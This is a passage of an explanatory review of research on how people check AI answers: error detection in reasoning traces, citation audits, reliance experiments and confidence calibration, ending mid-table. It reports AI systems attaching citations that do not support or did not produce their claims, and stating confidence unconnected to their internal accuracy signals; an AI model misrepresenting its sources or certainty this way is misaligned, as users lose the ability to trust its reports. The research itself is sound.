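Human readers have particular trouble noticing when written reasoning leaves something out. Suppose a man wants to give his walls two coats of paint, and a chatbot writes that the walls measure 48 square metres and a litre covers 12, so he needs 4 litres and should buy two tins. The arithmetic is correct, but it allows for only one coat.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice such omissions, along with contradictions and invented details. For 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, they had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images, write reasoning that led to a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. They planted errors in some of the reasoning and varied its tone. Each of 800 participants read one example, reported whether it contained an error, and then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with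 the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed about three in five omissions, even though the researchers had just asked them whether there was an error. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Omissions were also the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning that the researchers examined from six models. Participants who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict about as much as those who had read sound reasoning (4.08 against 4.21), while those who reported one agreed less (3.30). Agreement may have made people careless, but noticing an error may equally have lowered their agreement.

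The tone of the reasoning also affected how often people reported an error. They did so in 50.4% of cases when it used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% when it was neutral, and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages are too low to cover only flawed reasoning, so they evidently include sound reasoning, where reporting an error is a mistake. With a confident tone, people may therefore have raised fewer false alarms as well as missed more real errors. However, tone had the largest effect for omissions, which were real errors.

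### Arguments on one side and on both

Palod and colleagues used problems from the entrance examination for India's engineering colleges, which, unlike moral questions, have agreed answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems, and split them into five groups of 25. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation written afterwards with arguments for and against.

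| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations raised acceptance whether or not the answer was right. These figures only partly support that claim. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though of right ones much more. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which also varied sources, found that explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

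Palod and colleagues also measure what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increased it, but it was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%). It was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with arguments on both sides.

The explanation with both sides is still the most promising, because people who saw it accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so its advantage over no explanation is about seven judgements, which could easily be due to chance. People also accepted fewer right answers with it than with the trace.

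Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a separate model had written it afterwards. They rated the trace helpful in only 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A clear trace evidently made people more willing to accept an answer, even though accepting was the wrong response half the time.

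### Different layouts for the same problem

Other researchers have tried to make reasoning easier to check by changing its form. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people ten solutions each that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for school arithmetic problems. Participants had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the faulty step. One group read ordinary text. The other groups saw the same reasoning as highlighted text they could step through, as lines resembling code, or as a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

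People detected errors most often with the diagram (85.6%), followed by the code (82.5%), the interactive text (80.6%) and the ordinary text (73.5%). They were also slightly faster with the diagram. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error. If participants saw errors in that proportion, they soon had good reason to expect one every time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often each layout makes people doubt a correct solution.

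Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that plain text was the best of six formats. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research using these formats, and planted a single error in some of the results. Fifty people looked for the errors.

| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms | Preferred overall |
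|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller questions solved in turn | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer, no reasoning requested | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan followed by solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then filled in | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Participants voted the smaller-questions format best for pinpointing an error, although it produced the most false alarms. Small differences in the table mean little, because each percentage is based on fewer than fifty judgements and only two of the formats contained planted errors for the factual problems.

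The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues changed only the layout of the reasoning, and their plain version was a continuous passage. Lim and colleagues changed the instructions to the model, so their formats differed in content, and they displayed even the plain version as separate steps. Given both results, separating the steps seems to help readers, while a plan or template may only give them more to read before they reach the incorrect sum.

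### Checkable steps that did not help

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the idea of separate steps further. In each step, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B restated the goal and the facts that step relied on, so that readers could check it on its own. Readers could click to see which earlier steps it used. When they thought a step was wrong, they could write a correction, and the model would redo the solution from that point.

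Eighty people each checked four arithmetic solutions, two of them wrong. Those given the new format rated it more useful (5.83 out of 7, against 5.43 for ordinary reasoning) and easier to use. But they classified 62% of the original answers correctly, against 68% for the ordinary format, and their feedback led to a corrected answer in 36% of cases, against 60%. Neither difference in performance was statistically significant.

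The 36% and 60% figures exclude participants who never recognised a wrong answer. That leaves only 13 of the 37 people with the new format, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. The new format may therefore have made errors harder to notice, though the groups are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

### What might separate the helpful formats

Schröppel suspects that length cancelled out the benefit, because the new format produced about three times as much text. This is plausible, since restating every fact in the paint calculation would make each line easier to check but the one wrong line harder to find. Zhu and colleagues note from earlier work that explanations can also raise people's confidence in wrong answers even when they add no information. However, none of these experiments varied length alone, and in the engineering problems people made fewer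 correct judgements with the summaries than with the full traces, so brevity alone is evidently not enough.

Checkable steps help most when the error is in one of the steps and the reader knows enough to recognise it. School arithmetic meets both conditions, which is probably why separated steps did well there. They help little when the reasoning leaves something out. The man who is told to buy two tins of paint instead of four can verify every line and still miss the mistake unless he remembers the second coat. He would do better to list what the answer has to take into account before he reads the reasoning, although none of these studies tested that.

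Stated doubts seem to help when they are specific. In the moral scenarios, hedging was little better than a neutral tone, and it barely improved verifiability when applied to a model's least confident answers. Doubts did improve verifiability when they came from a disagreement with other attempts or from a failed fact-check. "This may be wrong" applies to every answer, whereas "two other attempts allowed for a second coat" shows the man exactly what to check. Arguments on both sides may also help by giving him a possible fault to look into, but a model can invent a plausible objection to a right answer.

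Newer models have surpassed nearly all the models in these experiments. This matters less for the planted errors, because a missing coat of paint is equally easy to overlook whichever model left it out. But newer models may make different mistakes from the ones researchers plant. Stronger models' wrong answers are hard to verify, which is some reason to expect those mistakes to be harder to spot.

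## Sources and other evidence shown with an answer

Because someone else wrote it, a source can support an answer independently, which the system's own reasoning cannot do. Suppose a tenant asks an AI search tool how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent. The tool answers "two months" and adds a link. If she opens the link and finds the two-month rule in the housing ministry's current guide, she has confirmed the answer. But the link may lead to a less useful page, and she may never open it.

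### Four questions about a citation

The tenant can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is trustworthy, and whether the system used it to produce the answer. A citation that meets one of these conditions may not meet the others.

The link might lead to a real page on the ministry's website that does not support the claim because it gives the notice period as one month. It might lead to a letting agent's blog post that supports the claim but was written before the law last changed, so she shouldn't trust it. Or it might lead to the ministry's current guide, which is trustworthy and does give two months, but which the system did not use, because the model produced the answer from its training data and the tool found a matching page afterwards.

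Whether a source is trustworthy depends partly on what the reader wants it for. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, considers whether a source is adequate for the user's situation and intended action, given the source's age, study design, population and institutional authority. An answer can also omit a fact that changes how readers should interpret the source, such as that a painkiller's maker paid for the trial. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, specify an audit for such omissions. When the evidence is incomplete, the audit leaves the case unresolved instead of assuming that the source is independent. They have tested it only on made-up records, so nobody knows yet how many real omissions it would catch.

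Whether the system used the source, like whether an explanation is faithful, matters little to a tenant who can check the answer herself. It matters more to people who don't open the link and assume that the answer came from it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that about 5% of the 168,510 pages ChatGPT cited in real conversations were not among its search results. Users may have supplied some of those pages themselves.

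A system can also read the right passage and fail to show it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. The quotes that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When another model searched for the missing evidence in the sections Claude had read, the share rose to 85.1%. A doctor checking the original answers would have had to find that evidence herself.

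### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two measures to score how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an answer about tenancy law makes 10 statements, 7 of which have full support, and contains 12 citations, 9 of which are sound:

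recall = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70

precision = 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75

Precision or recall alone can mislead. A tool that attaches a sound citation to only one of the ten statements has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.10, and the tenant cannot check the other nine. A tool that attaches five links to every statement, one that fully supports it and four that are irrelevant, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.20, and the tenant has to open many useless pages.

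The scores also depend on details that vary between studies. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a language model decides whether each uncited sentence makes a factual claim that needs a source. If it does, the sentence scores zero for recall. For precision, a passage passes even if it supports only some of the statement's key points. A stricter rule would give the same answer a lower score, so it is safest to compare scores within a single study. Neither recall nor precision measures whether a source is trustworthy, so an answer that rests entirely on the letting agent's outdated post could score 1 on both.

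### Audits of whether sources exist

Models that cannot search the web often invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) found that the share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, depending on the model. Among five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of responses were correct in every detail the researchers checked. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, but it answered only about half the time.

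Web search makes this problem much smaller. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) tested links from eight models with web search and from two research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. It counted a link as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this test, the models and agents invented 3.0% to 13.3% of their links, though the archive is incomplete and some of those pages may once have existed. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate, and OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%.

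Software can also catch many bad links before anyone sees them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that checks links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. People do not reliably check citations themselves. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 invented citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors and reviewers had evidently not looked these citations up.

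### Audits of whether sources support the claims

A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch. *Is this Citation on Point?* (August 2026) tested language models as checkers of legal citations. The models caught nearly all the easy mismatches, but their catch rate was 16 to 63 percentage points lower for hard ones. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, missed 40% of the cases in which the cited page of a court opinion did not support the point. With a prompt that tied the check to the cited page, models caught more of these cases but also flagged more valid citations.

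The most detailed recent audit of research assistants comes from the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. They tested whether each link worked, and a language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

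| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens a link and skims the page will usually find it relevant, so they can easily miss the problem shown by the low figures in the last column. Onweller and colleagues tested the effect of more searching on two models. When they raised the limit on uses of the search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages as they gather more material.

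The scoring may be somewhat harsh. When a link came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every earlier sentence that had no link, although it may have applied to only some of them. They checked only 50 to 100 of the judging model's decisions by hand. Even so, the gap between relevance and support is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Audits of medical answers also find that cited sources often do not fully support the claims. In June 2026, *OpenBioRQ* examined 4,649 real citations that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 gave in answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and did not support it in 15.9%. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites an earlier study by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which sources did not fully support 50% to 90%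 of medical responses, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

Those last two results are closer than they seem, because a single unsupported statement keeps a response from counting as fully supported. If each of five statements independently has a 70% chance of being supported, all five will be supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ = 0.168).

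*Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament* checked by hand 25 journal articles that Gemini cited in answers about knee injuries and found that 23 properly supported the answer, a much better result than in the larger audits. For one of the other two, Gemini had presented a hypothesis from the article as a finding. Twenty-five citations on one subject don't outweigh those audits, but support varies a great deal by question, and most of the audits used language models as judges.

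Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 gave similar results. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's news in Quebec every day for a month. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that they gave him 839 links, of which 311 led to an actual article, and that they described only 142 of those articles accurately.

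An audit may also misrepresent what ordinary users see. Researchers often send questions to a model through its API, where it can behave differently from the consumer product. *Sources of Truth* (2026), a September audit of answers about mental health, found that GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only half of the requests and cited 21 different websites in English, while ChatGPT itself cited 641.

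### Kim and colleagues' experiments with links

Audits measure the quality of citations, but a tenant may ignore even a good source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how sources affect people's decisions. They began by watching 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each: one general, one about health or law, and one mathematical. Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for sources or telling it that it was wrong.

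ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 initial attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13, and participants still agreed with it in 9 of those. Follow-up prompts hardly helped, since participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 second attempts. Across both rounds, participants reached a right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. For example, one participant at first accepted ChatGPT's answer to a sum about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked the sources and corrected it. ChatGPT had used the wrong board size.

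Participants also became suspicious when a response contradicted itself. One response stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted them twice. Kim and colleagues therefore tested explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a larger, preregistered experiment.

In that experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Each participant saw each format twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

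| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In Kim and colleagues' study, adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. For right answers without sources, it multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.8 (a log-odds increase of 0.60, p = .002). People were also more confident with an explanation and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether or not the answer was right.

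Sources raised agreement with right answers, from 67.2% to 73.4%, and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Their effect on the log odds of agreement was 0.83 lower for wrong answers than for right ones (p = .002). The rise for right answers was not statistically significant by itself, so the evidence supports a difference between the two effects but not a separate benefit when the system is right.

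The best display depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right only half the time, which favours displays that make people more sceptical. If a system were right 90% of the time and people responded to each display as they did here, those given only sources would answer 69% of questions correctly (0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8), against 74% for those who also got an explanation. People given the explanation would still accept a larger share of the wrong answers, but only 10% of answers would be wrong.

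Visible inconsistencies also reduced overreliance. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

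Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and only 45 opened one every time they were given links. Overall, participants opened at least one source in 25.8% of the cases where they had any. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source still usually went along with it, but they got the question right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to open a source, so some of this difference may come from the kind of person who checks.

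### Evidence in the same window

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach in *Show me the evidence* (January 2026). In their study, 208 people acted as fact-checkers and assessed eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could open two short pieces of evidence by clicking boxes in the same window. They then chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research.

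One group saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, a second saw an explanation of its verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage restated as a sentence. The system judged half of the claims correctly.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
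| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

Participants were about twice as likely to use right verdicts as wrong ones (73.4% against 35.7%), and the type of explanation made no significant difference. People in each group made about 69% of their decisions correctly, counting both using a right verdict and declining a wrong one as correct. But those who had an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because the explanation already quoted or summarised parts of it.

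Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and could name several things. They named the evidence in 67.8% of decisions, the explanation in 51.8%, the verdict in 41.1%, the system's certainty in 31.0% and their own knowledge in 20.3%. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, though both correlations were small.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the system successfully. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it because every group had the evidence. We also cannot compare their 35.7% directly with the 68% to 83% of wrong answers that people accepted in Kim's experiment. Warren's participants could easily choose to do more research if they had doubts, whereas Kim's had to commit to one answer or the other.

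### Why more people looked

People looked at the evidence far more often in Warren's study than in Kim's. In Warren's, 64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim and only three people opened none. In Kim's, 15% clicked on a source every time they had the chance and 61% never did. Ordinary use is probably closer to Kim's result. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

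Convenience is probably an important reason. Opening a box takes a moment and keeps the answer in view, whereas an external link opens a whole web page that the reader has to search for the relevant line. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations helped most when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. The explanations in Warren's study also referred to the evidence by number, so people knew where to look, but these references cannot be the main reason because people with no explanation opened the most evidence.

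The task also encouraged people to look at the evidence. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were about to publish an assessment, and gave them up to five minutes per claim. In early trials, when participants had to decide whether each claim was true, they often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the system, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to it. Kim's participants, by contrast, were answering trivia questions. The setting matters even when the links are equally easy to reach, since people in Kim's think-aloud study, with a researcher on the call, clicked on sources 63.8% of the time. Neither team compared external links with evidence in the window on the same task, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to convenience.

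### Sources as a badge of credibility

If most people don't open sources, a link may mainly make an answer look well researched. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants reacted this way, writing that answers with sources felt more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. In the think-aloud study, one participant took a citation to imply that the information had come from that source. A citation added after the answer was written would give that impression falsely.

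The ratings in the main experiment also fit this objection. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of Theta's justification from 2.81 to 3.90. Yet they agreed with the wrong answers less often, and even people who didn't open the links agreed with 75.8% of them, compared with 80.5% when there were no links. So the badge seems to have improved people's opinion of the answers without making them accept more wrong ones. This comparison is rough, because people who ignore links may differ from everyone else.

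The result could be different for bad sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park cite earlier work in which citations raised trust even when they were irrelevant, but people who checked a mismatched citation reported much lower trust. In their own pilot study, some answers to trivia questions had a matching source and others had a working link to something unrelated. Half of the answers also began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". People checked the source in 70% of cases with such a phrase and 30% without one. After checking, they accepted 57.8% of answers with a matching source and 16.1% of those with a mismatched one.

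Only six people took part, so these figures are at most a reason to run a proper experiment. Together with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that when people had not opened the source, they accepted nearly every answer with a mismatched source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. This is odd because people who haven't opened a source have little way of knowing whether it matches. The researchers also report acceptance by whether the source matched, not by whether the answer was right, so the study does not show whether the doubtful phrase reduced overreliance.

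A source's name can also make an answer seem trustworthy. In a survey reported by Reeves (2026) in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, people's trust in AI answers depended on the news brands cited. That is sensible if the brand published the claim, but a misattributed claim would gain the same trust. Warren and colleagues removed the names of sources for this reason, and participants looked for other signs of credibility. Some found evidence more credible because it contained statistics, although they did not know who had compiled them.

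### Sources that the researchers selected

In both main experiments, the researchers chose the materials. Kim and colleagues picked twelve questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, which is why participants who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong. They took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Warren and colleagues took eight claims and their evidence from a collection of fact-checks, edited the explanations, and told participants to consider the evidence reasonably reliable.

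These choices made the experiments cleaner, but they also spared participants most of the checking that a citation normally requires. Participants did not have to wonder whether a source was invented, and they had little reason to doubt its quality. A tenant who opens a link like those in the audits may well find a page about rent that never mentions two months. If she reads it closely, the missing rule should make her suspicious, even if the tool's answer is right. If she only sees that the page is about rent, she may become more confident in the answer. Neither experiment measured how often people read a source closely or only notice its topic.

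## Confidence figures, second opinions and mechanical tests

A user given reasons and sources must still judge the answer for herself. She may prefer something closer to a verdict: the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, a second system's answer, or a test that a computer runs by fixed rules. How much each can confirm depends largely on how independent it is of the system that gave the answer.

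Suppose the owner of a small removals firm asks a chatbot whether she has to register for sales tax. In her country, a firm must register once its sales over any twelve months pass €80,000. The chatbot answers no and gives its confidence as 90%. A second chatbot also answers no. Her bookkeeping program adds up last year's invoices and gets €74,000. The confidence figure comes from the same chatbot as the first answer, so it isn't an independent check. The second chatbot is a separate program, but it may have learned the same mistakes from the same websites. The invoice total doesn't depend on either chatbot.

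### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a system gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and about 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

To score a system as a whole, researchers often sort its answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This is the expected calibration error:

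ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

If the same system also gave 100 answers with 60% confidence and got 55 right, the gap in that band is 5 points. The two bands are the same size, so the error is (20 + 5) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points.

A confidence figure can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. A system that is right on 70% of questions and puts 70% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

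The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. For the 100 answers given with 90% confidence, of which 70 were right, the score is (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) ÷ 100 = 0.25. The system would have scored the same by putting 50% on every answer. If it had put 70% on each, matching the share it got right, it would have scored 0.21.

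### Where the figure comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and researchers can read its confidence from those probabilities. If "no" has a probability of 0.54 and "yes" 0.06, rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives 90% for "no". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated when the models chose among answers listed in the question. Open questions are harder, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, which divides the probability among them. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability it assigns to "true".

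Repeated sampling gives a confidence figure without access to the model's probabilities. Language models choose words partly at random, so someone can ask the same question ten times and count the answers. If nine of the ten are no, the confidence is 90%. This measures how consistent the model is, and a model that has learned an outdated tax threshold will be consistently wrong.

The easiest method is to ask the model for a number, which it generates like any other text. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks by typing computer commands, asks for the probability of success five times before each task and averages the answers. The stated number may have little connection to anything else inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but the signal behind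 their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Calibration improved substantially when the researchers steered the stated figure towards the internal one.

All these confidence figures come from the system being checked. If the chatbot has misread the tax rule, every method can still produce a high figure for its wrong answer. An audit of its past figures would add independent evidence but, like the dosing program's track record, would not show which answers are wrong.

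### What models know and what people think they know

Most people who use a chatbot never see the probabilities it assigns to its answers and have to infer its confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its default explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares how well the model's probabilities and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

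| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance, although the models contained information that could have helped them. People also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. To cover all levels of model confidence, the researchers picked many questions on which the models had low confidence scores. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

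In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some consisted of only the answer and that phrase. People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty, but also when the explanation was longer, even though the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect.

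Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches its probabilities, by keeping only the judgements in which the phrase a person saw happened to fit the answer's probability, such as a doubtful phrase on a low-probability answer. In these cases people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The wording can only be as useful as the probability it reflects, which is why hedging helped so little in Zhu and colleagues' study.

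Better estimates did not lead to more right answers on the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Few of them knew enough to replace an answer they doubted with a correct one. The owner of the removals firm would be in a better position, because she could ask an accountant when the wording expressed doubt.

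### Calibration of models in 2026

The models in that study are old, and their successors are much more accurate but still not reliably calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. It rated nearly every answer between 90 and 100, so its ratings could do little to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

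*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than random guessing with honestly stated confidence. More reasoning and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better, so a user can't assume that upgrading a model makes its confidence figures more trustworthy. Two models beat the human tester, but one person's result is little evidence about people in general.

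Poorly calibrated confidence figures can still rank answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The AUC was 0.714, meaning that in about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved problem the higher probability. Such figures could help a mathematician decide which problems to give the model, though she would still have to check any proof it produced.

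### The arithmetic of agreement

A second system can reveal a mistake to which the first gave a high confidence figure, unless it makes the same mistake. Suppose two chatbots are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions about tax. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on 68%, and when they agree they are right 64 ÷ 68 = 94% of the time.

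Now suppose that the two chatbots tend to get the same questions wrong, and both are wrong on 12%. Each is wrong on 20%, so each is wrong alone on 8%, and both are right on 72%. They agree on 84% of questions and are right on 72 ÷ 84 = 86% of those. If they always made the same mistakes, they would be right on 80% of the questions they agreed on, the same as either chatbot alone.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
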